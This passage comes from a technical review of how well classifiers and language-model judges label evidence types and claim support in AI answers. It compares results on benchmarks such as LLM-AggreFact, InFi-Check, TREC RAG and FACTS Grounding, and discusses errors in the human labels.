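Hansen and Hershcovich had five crowd workers label each of 597 tweets in relation to debate topics such as "We should reduce the consumption of meat". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The workers reached 0.63 on whether a tweet was for or against the topic and 0.47 on whether it made a claim, but only 0.15 on evidence and its type. If chance would give 30% agreement, a kappa of 0.15 means two workers chose the same label about 40% of the time.

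Hansen and Hershcovich attribute the low figure mainly to the number of labels, but say the judgement may be inherently subjective. The instructions also required one label per tweet and topic, so workers had to decide which piece of evidence was the main one. The same tweet could have different evidence types for different topics.

It is also unclear what counts as a "study". Hansen and Hershcovich give as an example a tweet that cites research from 2022 on diet and life expectancy but leaves the number of extra years as a quiz question. Rinott and colleagues might well have rejected this tweet, because they count it as an error when their system offers a passage that mentions a relevant inquiry without giving its results.

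The main classifier results from Hansen and Hershcovich cover only whether a tweet contains evidence, not which type. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The best F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.64, against 0.49 for random guessing. That result is doubtful because the best model, a search model, had also helped select the tweets for the dataset. The workers agreed so little that a higher score would also have been hard to interpret.

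### Labels that ignore whether the evidence is true

Hansen and Hershcovich told their workers to label the type of evidence regardless of "whether the evidence is true or not". This makes sense for a study of how people argue, but it means that a passage can be labeled correctly even if what it says is false. Three made-up answers about the bridge illustrate this.

A classifier that labels the kind of evidence an answer offers should label "A 2019 survey of 300 drivers found that most want the bridge reopened to lorries" as "study". That label is correct even if a language model invented the survey.

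Another answer gives 1987 as the year the bridge closed to lorries, and cites one driver's memory of being turned back that summer. Its label is "anecdotal", which describes only the evidence included in the answer. Many readers would take the label as a sign of weakness, but the claim is true and the leaflet supports it.

The third answer quotes a professor of heart surgery who says that the bridge can safely carry lorries. By definition this isn't expert evidence, since a surgeon has no known expertise on bridges. But a classifier that looks for a title and a verb such as "says" would probably label it "expert", and so could an annotator who didn't recognise the professor's name. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which the professor's statement would be the grounds for the conclusion. The argument also needs a warrant,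 the often unstated rule that makes the grounds relevant. Here the warrant would be "surgeons can judge the strength of bridges", which is a bad one. An evidence-type label describes only the grounds, so it doesn't show whether the warrant is good.

Evidence of a recognised type can also fall well short of entailing the claim. Rinott and colleagues point out that an anecdote may be persuasive in a debate even though nobody could infer from it that the claim is true. Conversely, a sentence can entail a claim without counting as evidence for it. They reject "Doping can ultimately damage your health" as evidence that doping can be harmful because it merely repeats the claim, although a support classifier would accept it.

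The scheme also has no clear category for answers that cite documents. "According to the leaflet, the bridge opened in 1911" names a source, so it isn't a "fact" as Hansen and Hershcovich define it. It isn't a study or an anecdote either, and whether the leaflet counts as an expert depends on who wrote it.

### The standing of the source

People can easily confuse the type of evidence with the reputation of its source or the way a claim differs from that source. Suppose an answer says that a council survey counted 400 lorries a day on the bridge, and cites a local newspaper that gives the figure as 40. The evidence type is "study", the newspaper may have an excellent reputation, and the mismatch is a wrong number. Each label could change without affecting the other two.

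Vink and colleagues tested a system that breaks documents into the parts of an argument. The four professionals who tried it distinguished the role that evidence plays in an argument from its standing, which depended on authority, credibility, recency and context. Four people are too few to show how common this view is, but two studies that play the same role in an argument can deserve different weight.

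Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, checked how credible an answer's sources were as well as whether they supported it. They gave four chat assistants with web search 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics, including health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They used six prompts for each claim, three written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim and three as if by one who believed it.

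The credibility ratings for cited websites came mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 web domains. The researchers also used a list of fact-checking organisations and some rules of their own, such as treating government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed. A language model, Llama 3.3, then split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the cited pages, judging support from credible and non-credible sources separately.

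| Assistant | Share of rated sources that are credible | Claims supported by any cited source | Claims supported by credible sources | Claims supported by non-credible sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4o when any source counts and slightly lower when only credible sources count, although the margins of error overlap in the second comparison. On average, non-credible sources supported few claims, but when Qwen Chat cited at least one, about 60% of the factual claims in the answer relied on such sources.

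Much of the gap between the second and third columns of percentages probably comes from unrated sources rather than bad ones, since a source with no rating counts as neither credible nor non-credible. The gap is widest for claims about local matters, where GPT-5 had support for 83% of its claims but credible support for only 64%. Vykopal and colleagues say this is because credible information is harder to find on local topics. It may also be because a ratings site with 8,000 domains leaves out many local newspapers.

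Relying so heavily on one ratings body has other drawbacks. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings include judgements about political orientation and may reflect regional or cultural bias. The ratings also apply to whole websites, so a careless article in a good newspaper counts as credible.

Another weakness is that the support labels all come from a single judge model. The researchers considered human annotation infeasible at this scale. On health, Qwen Chat had credible support for 80.8% of its claims but support from any source for only 77.3%. The first figure shouldn't exceed the second if both cover the same claims, so either the two averages cover different answers or the judge was inconsistent.

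### The kind of mismatch between claim and source

A two-label support classifier labels both a wrong date and an invented collision "unsupported". Fine-grained mismatch labels distinguish these errors, which helps whoever corrects the answer. A classifier needs the source to assign a mismatch label, but not to label the type of evidence an answer offers.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses six types of error. The examples below are variations on an invented source sentence, "An inspector found cracks, so the council closed the bridge to lorries in 1987." The last two columns give the share of each type that two OpenAI models labelled correctly when given no worked examples.

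| Type of error | Example | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate (wrong action or relation) | The council opened the bridge to lorries in 1987 | 80% | 64% |
| Entity (wrong person or thing) | The council closed the bridge to buses in 1987 | 76% | 57% |
| Circumstance (wrong time, place or manner) | The council closed the bridge to lorries in 1978 | 45% | 62% |
| Co-reference (confusion over who or what did something) | An inspector found cracks and closed the bridge to lorries | 50% | 42% |
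| Discourse link (reversed cause or order) | Cracks appeared because the council closed the bridge to lorries | 3% | 17% |
| Extrinsic (added information) | The council closed the bridge to lorries in 1987 after a collision | 84% | 61% |
| No error | The council closed the bridge to lorries in 1987 | 85% | 41% |

Bai and colleagues made these test cases by having language models write accurate claims about news and encyclopedia articles and then insert one error of a chosen type. People checked all 519 cases in the benchmark. Balanced accuracy, here the mean of the seven rates, was 60.5% for GPT-4o and 49.1% for GPT-5, against about 14% for random guessing. GPT-5 recognised only 41% of the accurate claims. Most claims in a good answer are accurate, so its most frequent failure in practice would be false alarms. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

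Bai and colleagues also trained their own checkers, which reached 91% and 92% on the benchmark. The training data came from the same procedure as the benchmark, though from different documents. On FRANK, an older collection of errors in machine-written summaries, the checkers scored about 77%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model given one worked example, did equally well. Most of the checkers' advantage on the benchmark may therefore come from training on errors inserted in the same way.

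A competition called SciHal 2025 tested similar labels on answers from a research assistant that cites scientific abstracts. Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, describe it as one of the nine competing teams. One task used three labels: entailment, contradiction and unverifiable. The other had eight:

- entailment
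- unrelated and unverifiable
- related but unverifiable
- misrepresentation
- missing information
- numeric error
- entity error
- opposite meaning

The organisers had used a language model to insert errors into about 75% of the claims, so most of the mistakes weren't the assistant's.

The team came second on the eight-label task with an F1 of 0.50. The same kind of model, an entailment model with further training, scored only 0.57 on the three-label task, so most of the difficulty was present even with three labels. The organisers had filled the test set with claims on which a human expert and a language model had disagreed, which would lower any system's score.

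Schopf and colleagues also found that annotators labeled very similar cases differently. When a claim included information that the source lacked, they sometimes chose "contradiction" and sometimes "unverifiable", with almost the same justification. Finer labels depend on this distinction, which two-label schemes avoid.

### What an evidence-type label adds to a support label

One use of these labels is to select claims for checking. Christensen, Yadav and Belongie (2023), in *Prompt, Condition, and Generate*, applied the labels from Hansen and Hershcovich to tweets on subjects such as cryptocurrency and baby formula. They tested crowd workers on the difference between claims, arguments and evidence types, then asked whether each tweet was a bare claim or an argument with some kind of evidence other than a study. They aimed to reduce a long debate to a short list of poorly backed claims for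 fact-checkers to examine.

The same rule would work badly on a language model's answers because it would skip every invented study. It may be better to check claims labelled "study" or "expert" first, since they usually name a source that a checker can look for and readers are more likely to trust them. A support classifier or a search can then show whether the study exists and what it found.

Counting the labels can also show which kinds of evidence are most common in a collection of texts. On Wikipedia, expert evidence was the most common type, whereas on Twitter most evidence was normative or anecdotal. Counting the labels in a model's answers could show, for instance, whether it cites studies when answering questions about vaccines but appeals to values when answering questions about diet.

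In *Utilizing LLMs to Investigate the Disputed Role of Evidence*, Curran, Chapman and Conway (2025) used GPT-4 to label sentences about evidence in policy documents on e-cigarettes. The labels recorded whether each sentence presented e-cigarettes as helpful to public health, harmful or neither, rather than the type of evidence it offered. In the Australian documents, 38% of the sentences presented e-cigarettes as harmful, compared with 9% in the British ones, although both countries drew on much the same research. The counts show a difference in emphasis but don't establish which country is right.

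Labels for direction also seem easier to apply. Two of the researchers labelled 200 sentences and agreed with a kappa of 0.84, and GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.90. The comparison with the 0.15 for evidence types isn't entirely fair, because those annotators were crowd workers choosing among six labels for informal tweets.

These studies don't show how accurate evidence-type labels would be on language models' answers, because Rinott and colleagues used Wikipedia, and Hansen and Hershcovich and Christensen and colleagues used tweets. Vykopal and colleagues labelled the parts of chat assistants' answers by kind of statement, such as fact, claim, instruction or question, rather than by the kind of evidence offered. They checked only facts and claims for support, which left out between 11% (Perplexity) and 24% (Qwen Chat) of the parts.

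They also had to add a label for reported claims, such as a mention of "claims circulating online". Without it, when the assistant was only describing a rumour, their system often treated the rumour as the assistant's own claim and marked it as contradicted by the evidence. Evidence-type labels would have the same problem with an answer that quotes an expert in order to disagree.

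## How often support labels match human judgement

The best classifiers of late 2026 reach about 80% balanced accuracy on the main public collection of claims with human support labels. That average covers easy and hard material, and some of the disagreement comes from mistakes in the human labels.

### Eleven datasets and one average

The collection is LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark behind the public ranking mentioned earlier. It combines eleven datasets of claims paired with documents, with a label for whether the documents support each claim. According to LLM-AggreFact, expert annotators labelled all eleven. The test set has 29,320 claims, and a separate development set has 30,420, so developers can tune a system without using the test claims used to rank it.

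The ranking scores each system by its balanced accuracy on each of eleven datasets, then takes the unweighted mean. The table shows the range of scores for the six systems with the highest published averages, as recorded by Hobbs and Hinson in November 2026. The last column shows the scores for GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's own panel of three models.

| Dataset | Source of the claims | Test claims | Share supported | Six leading systems | GauntletScore |
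|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 80% | 59.0–60.6 | 60.0 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles | 558 | 90% | 63.9–67.8 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 76% | 72.4–75.3 | 74.7 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 73% | 71.4–78.6 | 77.5 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 51% | 75.5–78.6 | 75.0 |
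| FactCheck-GPT | Chatbot answers | 1,566 | 24% | 77.0–80.8 | 80.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 81% | 79.7–83.7 | 80.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their citations | 358 | 31% | 82.7–87.1 | 81.9 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 59% | 82.7–89.2 | 89.3 |
| RAGTruth | Text written from supplied passages | 16,371 | 92% | 87.0–90.5 | 87.8 |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 23% | 88.6–91.6 | 90.6 |

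Scores differ far more between datasets than between systems. The top five published averages lie between 78.5 and 79.5, but all five systems score about 90 on REVEAL and only about 60 on ExpertQA, where random guessing would score 50. Accuracy on long answers to specialist questions is therefore likely to be much lower than the average.

The plain mean also gives some claims much more weight than others. RAGTruth supplies more than half of the test claims but counts for only one-eleventh of the score. AggreFact-CNN has the same weight but only 57 unsupported claims. A different label on one of those 57 moves the CNN score by 0.88 points and the overall average by 0.08 points. That 0.08 is larger than the 0.06-point gap at the top of the ranking between GauntletScore (79.51) and nimble-v4-max, a decision model from Bespoke Labs (79.45).

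Hobbs and Hinson estimated the uncertainty in their score by redrawing the claims at random 10,000 times and scoring each new set. The resulting 95% interval, 78.47 to 80.53, contains the averages of nimble-v4-max and the next three systems, Clef, Decider and Jev, so the order of these four is weak evidence that one is better than another. The ranking doesn't include intervals.

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore and own shares in it, but they took precautions against favouring their own product. They froze the system before the first test claim, set in advance the points at which they might stop the run, and ran each claim once. They also released a label for every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. But nobody else can rerun the system, because they keep its code, its prompts and the identities of its three models secret. The benchmark's labels are also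 public, so any model on the ranking may have been trained on them.

On the full test set, GauntletScore, a panel of three models, beat its two decision models by 1.66 points (95% interval 0.80 to 2.53) and 2.17 points (1.29 to 3.06). Hobbs and Hinson tested the third member, a general language model, alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. The panel led by 0.37 points on that sample (interval −0.66 to 1.37), so the test doesn't establish that the panel is more accurate than that model.

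GauntletScore's clearest gain was on AggreFact-CNN, where a summary of several sentences often contains one wrong detail. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, while one of its decision models caught 21. It also got 15 CNN claims right that this model got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. Without the panel, the general language model scored 75.0 on the sampled CNN claims, close to the panel's 77.1.

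### Equal scores with different errors

Two systems can reach the same balanced accuracy while making different errors, a point Hobbs and Hinson credit to Godbole and Jia (2025). To measure how much the errors can differ, do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims, 45 from each dataset, to the decision model Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, mean of eleven datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
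| Supported claims passed, out of 297 | 243 | 218 |
| Unsupported claims passed, out of 198 | 46 | 28 |
| False-verification rate | 23.2% | 14.1% |

The two averages are almost the same, but Jev passes many more unsupported claims and Astra wrongly rejects more supported ones. Both systems passed the same 24 unsupported claims, Jev alone passed another 22, and Astra alone passed four. Jev's false-verification rate is 9.1 points higher (95% interval 4.5 to 13.6), and the difference remained significant after Do Rosario and Atef corrected for multiple tests.

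The sample is too small to show that the two systems are equally accurate. The interval for the difference in balanced accuracy runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's. Only four unsupported claims come from RAGTruth, so an error on one of them would change a system's average by about 1.1 points, twice the difference between Jev and Astra. In an earlier run on the same sample, Jev labelled seven claims differently and its average was 0.8 points lower.

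There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. The claims came from the development set, and the sample includes only claims that Jev had answered successfully in a trial run. Jev's published test-set average of 78.7 is above the interval for its score here (68.5 to 77.9), possibly because the claims or instructions differed. Because their company sells claim verification, Do Rosario and Atef also have a commercial interest in cheap checking, but they released their predictions and prompts for others to inspect.

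GauntletScore's members differ in much the same way as Jev and Astra, with the general language model stricter in both 2026 comparisons. On the sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore's two decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. Its general language model correctly labelled 80% of each.

### When the human label is wrong

A classifier that disagrees with a human label may be right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. They first removed claims that nobody could check without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims that copied the document almost word for word. They then balanced the labels, which left 1,749 examples.

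Reading every example would have taken too long, so Seo and colleagues used language models to find suspicious labels:

1. Four models labelled every example and explained their reasoning.
2. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the examples.
3. Judge models checked whether the dissenting explanation was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 examples.
4. Two of the researchers read each of these and decided whether the model was right and whether the case was debatable. Each example took about four minutes.

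Two readers reviewed 344 of the 1,749 examples. They found that 117 were mislabelled (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The model was simply wrong in only the remaining 68. The readers disagreed on nearly half of the 344 at first, and a second round of reading settled which disagreements were mistakes by a reader.

Seo and colleagues warn that these percentages don't apply directly to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples. The search could have missed errors, since nobody reread the examples on which all four models agreed with the human label. But the readers saw a model's argument before they decided, which may have persuaded them to accept some doubtful corrections.

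Most of the changes affected claims labelled "unsupported". In AggreFact-CNN, cleaning reduced the number of unsupported claims from 47 to 21 and raised the number of supported claims from 47 to 62. In ExpertQA, unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29. The leading systems score worst on these two datasets, which may be partly because of faulty labels. Faulty labels can't fully explain the low scores on AggreFact-CNN, because GauntletScore does much better than the others on the original labels.

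Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous examples in a set called GrayFacts and the rest, with corrected labels, in ClearFacts. They sorted the ambiguous examples into four main kinds, though 2.5% didn't fit any of them. The bridge example in the table is invented, and the others are based on theirs.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Why readers can disagree | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is incomplete or refers to something indirectly | The document gives only a person's surname, but the claim gives the full name |
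| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence has several meanings, or is vague | The leaflet says the bridge closed "after a strike", and the claim says a labour dispute closed it, though "strike" could also mean that a lorry hit it |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The inference needs a fact that is missing from the document | The document mentions H₂O, and the claim mentions water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The required precision is unclear | The document gives 1000.3, and the claim gives 1000 |

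One example can belong to more than one kind. In a case from AggreFact-CNN, a model accepted a claim because it took "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the football club Manchester United. An annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have rejected the claim, so the right label depends on what the reader knows, as with Phil Rudd and Tauranga. Seo and colleagues classed this mainly as a knowledge case, but it is also contextual, because the document never gives the club's full name.

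Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of the tested models by F1 score, averaged over the two labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, with its score increasing from 72.7 to 85.4. A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck improved from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second to fifth, as o1 and two other reasoning models overtook it.

The method may have favoured some of these models. Seo and colleagues excluded from the ranking the four models that had flagged suspicious labels, but two of those were OpenAI models, so they may reason much as o1 does. A label could change only if one of the four had disagreed with it, which gives similar models more chances to gain from the corrections. GrayFacts contains only examples where at least one large model had rejected the original label, which probably helps explain why o1 scored 9.4 on it, lower than the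 13.5 of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the datasets follow different conventions for borderline cases.

The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of labels in ClearFacts but only 69.2% in GrayFacts, which contains the ambiguous examples. If faulty and debatable labels are roughly as common in the full benchmark, gaps of a point or less between systems may reflect how well each one matches the annotators' habits.

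### People and GPT-4o at TREC

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's support labels with those of trained human judges, using answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. Teams built the systems for the retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track of NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which required them to answer questions from web passages and cite a passage for each sentence. Each judge saw a sentence and the first passage it cited, and chose full, partial or no support.

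For 22 of the questions, the human judges did not see GPT-4o's labels, and they agreed with the model on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Based on the totals for each label, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.33.

GPT-4o was more lenient than people, labelling 18% of the pairs "no support" compared with people's 35%. For 15% of all pairs, people chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". Thakur and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to label a sentence "partial support" merely because it had a similar theme to the passage.

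Reducing the same results to two labels allows a rough comparison with LLM-AggreFact. If only full support counts as supported, as in the strict definition used here, GPT-4o passed about 75% of the sentences that people had passed and about 27% of those that people had not. That gives a balanced accuracy of about 74%, so the difficulty of matching human judgement isn't confined to one benchmark.

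For the other 14 questions, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The different questions may explain some of the rise, but the judges may also have deferred to the model. Human labels that start from a model's suggestions can make that model look more accurate than it is.

Thakur and colleagues then gave another person 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human judge had disagreed. Among the pairs that the first judge had labelled without suggestions, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51%, agreed with the first judge on 31%, and chose the third label for the rest. This is partly because each judge favoured a different label. The first judges chose "no support" for 47% of the 537 pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half, and the new judge chose "full support" for half.

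Some human errors were oversights. One sentence in an answer about Taylor Swift said that she and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the human judge chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues found that people sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o made other mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or overlooking the end of a long sentence.

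The recheck covered only disagreements, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than people overall. GPT-4o and the first judge may also have both been wrong on some pairs where they agreed. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more often than the new judge did. That is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, since the two models may share a bias towards "partial support".

Despite these disagreements over individual sentences, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 systems similarly. Kendall's tau was above 0.79, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, so they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Errors can largely cancel when scores average many sentences, but averaging doesn't make the label on any single sentence more reliable.

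Later work at TREC has compared automatic and human judges on related tasks. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), an automatic judge that graded answers against a rubric matched human assessors on 86.7% of labels, but kappa was only 0.50. These figures imply that chance alone would have given about 73% agreement. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports agreement of 0.30 to 0.34 for the best automatic judgements of relevance. Relevance differs from support, because a passage can be about the right subject without establishing the claim.

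Not every newer model is as lenient as GPT-4o. Astra labelled 50% of the 495 claims supported, compared with 60% for the annotators, and GPT-5 rejected most of the accurate claims in the tests by Bai and colleagues described earlier. The prompts and claims differed, so these results don't establish a trend, but they do show that correcting for GPT-4o's leniency could make a newer judge's results worse.

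### Changes in wording that move the label

A support label should change when the facts in a claim change, but not when only the wording does. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether six automatic scorers behave this way. Three of the scorers, SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck, were described earlier. The others were UniEval, another trained scorer; QuestEval, which generates questions about a summary and its source and compares the answers; and a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

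Their first test measured how much scorers depend on superficial clues. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. They called a summary easy if this classifier was right with high confidence and hard if it was wrong with more than minimal confidence. All six scorers did worse on hard summaries than on easy ones. Performance dropped sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

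This suggests that the scorers rely partly on shallow clues, but some of the drop may come from faulty labels. If a summary copies its source closely and an annotator wrongly marks it unsupported, the small classifier will probably predict "supported", so the summary will count as hard. Correctly rating it as supported will lower a scorer's measured performance. Ramprasad and Wallace used the original labels, so their test doesn't separate the two causes.

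A second test compared harmless edits with real corrections. People had corrected summaries with known errors, and GPT-4 had paraphrased or simplified summaries without changing the facts. A good scorer should raise its score after a correction and leave it nearly unchanged after a paraphrase. Some scorers, including SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore, changed their scores more after harmless edits than after corrections. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. GPT-4o-mini distinguished the two kinds of edit most reliably.

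Rewordings that used negation were a particular problem for MiniCheck and UniEval, which often gave them lower scores. In one summary, an author "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day". In the reworded version, the author didn't realise the test was not on the day they thought. GPT-4 may have occasionally introduced real errors when rewording, though Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

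Adding text that contains no facts, such as the unfinished phrase "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, also raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by an average of 0.1 to 0.15. It hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores. In one example, chosen to show the effect most clearly, AlignScore's score for a claim about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the added sentence would have changed the label from unsupported to supported.

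GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the document it was supposed to use. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia texts and altered versions in which some facts were false, along with summaries that matched one version or the other. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the genuine texts and 3.1% with the altered texts. The difference was statistically significant, but even with the altered texts, GPT-4o-mini ranked the two summaries correctly or tied them about 97% of the time.

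These figures describe GPT-4o-mini and scorers from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how large the effects are in current judges. A 2026 result is similar to the finding about paraphrases. Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, and that its errors there came mostly from strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or a claim over a trivial missing detail. However, they based this explanation on a sample of 30 errors that AI agents read and no person checked.

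Document length may also matter, but the evidence is less direct. GauntletScore averaged 81.0 on documents under 200 words and 77.4 on those of 800 words or more. One of its decision models alone scored 80.2 and 74.7. The short and long documents come from different mixtures of datasets, so some of the gap may reflect subject matter or label quality.

Worked examples in a prompt also change the labels. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples, three for each of three labels, and gave the same ones to twelve language models, including models from early 2025 such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All but one did better on ClearFacts with the examples, and o1's F1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7. Seo and colleagues suggest that examples show a model how to treat borderline cases that a short instruction can't easily cover. Comparing a specialised classifier with a language model given a prompt without examples may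 therefore underestimate the language model.

### Correct answers with known amounts of damage

Another way to test a scorer is to add more and more errors to a correct answer and check whether the score falls as the errors increase. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* for 100 questions that people had typed into Google. Their program produced five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its important facts changed. The scorers compared each version with the original correct answer, which served as the evidence.

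In one answer, Independence Day celebrates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. The first damaged version changes this date to 5 August 1776, and the second also changes the year to 1781. By the fourth, the holiday is "an unofficial event" and the colonies have escaped Spanish rule. The damaged versions keep nearly the same sentences as the original, so a scorer can't detect the errors from style alone.

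Gharsallah and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare each scorer's results with the amount of damage. A perfect scorer would get a tau of −1, because its score would fall each time the damage increased.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Six open language models, each judging the whole answer | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, which splits answers into claims, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 |
| An open language model to split the answer and an entailment model to label the claims | −0.94 to −0.96 |

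The methods that split answers into claims tracked the damage more closely than the judges that assessed each answer as a whole. An entailment model working on claims from a 12-billion-parameter model did better than a 70-billion-parameter judge, so size wasn't decisive. The advantage of splitting answers is consistent with GauntletScore's improvement when it checked news summaries one sentence at a time.

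The test's design probably favours splitting answers into claims, however. The program changes roughly a fifth of the selected facts at each step, and RAGAS measures how many claims the answer and the reference share. Its average score fell from 1 to about 0.2, much as expected from this design. A judge that gave the lowest score to any answer with a wrong date would do badly on this test because it would score one error the same as five, even though it would be applying the rule that one unsupported claim makes an answer ungrounded.

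The amounts of damage are also approximate. Two evaluators compared the program's versions for 20 questions with a human expert's versions. They mostly found them equally good, but agreement between the evaluators was low (kappa 0.11). Some changes left the main point of a long answer intact, and others made the answer contradict itself. The models that judged whole answers were open models from 2025 or earlier, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the gap in the table may not apply to a judge such as Astra.

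## How support labels become scores for language models

A support classifier labels individual claims or answers, but people who compare language models usually want one number for each model. Evaluators therefore collect many answers from a model, label them with the classifier, and report the share that pass or fail. That share depends on how often the model makes unsupported claims, but also on the counting rules and the classifier's errors.

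### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a public ranking run by Google, tests whether a model can answer from a document without adding anything to it. People wrote 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as law, medicine or finance. Half of the requests are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. The scoring has five steps:

1. The model answers each request, with instructions to use only the document.
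2. Judge models decide whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it is ineligible.
3. Each judge decides whether the answer is grounded. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it.
4. Each judge's score is the share of answers that are both eligible and grounded.
5. The model's final score is the average of the judges' scores.

The second step disqualifies evasive answers because they are easy to support. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. An answer that the company "faced challenges" that affected its revenue is grounded, but it gives none of the reasons in the report. In the first version of the ranking, disqualifying such answers lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models.

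The filter probably misses many evasive answers. In a test on 450 human-labelled answers, each of the three original judges seems to have missed more than 60% of the ineligible ones. (Jacovi and colleagues don't state which label their miss rates refer to, but if it were the eligible label, the judges would have rejected most acceptable answers.) The filter also disqualified an answer only if all three judges rejected it.

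For the third step, two of the original judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, labelled each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of evidence. To label a sentence "supported", the judge had to copy out an excerpt that fully entailed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the third judge, used a different prompt. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own answers, by 3.23% on average in this study.

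In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues released a second version as one of the four factuality tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. They kept the requests but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' prompt. They also compared the old and new judges on a different set of human-labelled answers. The table shows the share of answers that each judge passed in the two tests of the judges. The figures for the second test are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report.

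| Judge | Grounded answers passed, first test | Ungrounded answers passed, first test | Grounded answers passed, second test | Ungrounded answers passed, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 56% | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 32% | 88% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 45% | 79% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 73% | 32% |

The new judges catch more ungrounded answers than the old ones did on the second test, but they also reject many grounded answers. The old judges did much worse on the second test than on the first. Different prompts may be part of the reason, since each judge used the prompt that suited it best in the first test. The answers in the second test may also have contained subtler errors. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's false-verification rate was 32% on one set of answers and 71% on another, so the first rate was a poor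 predictor of the second.

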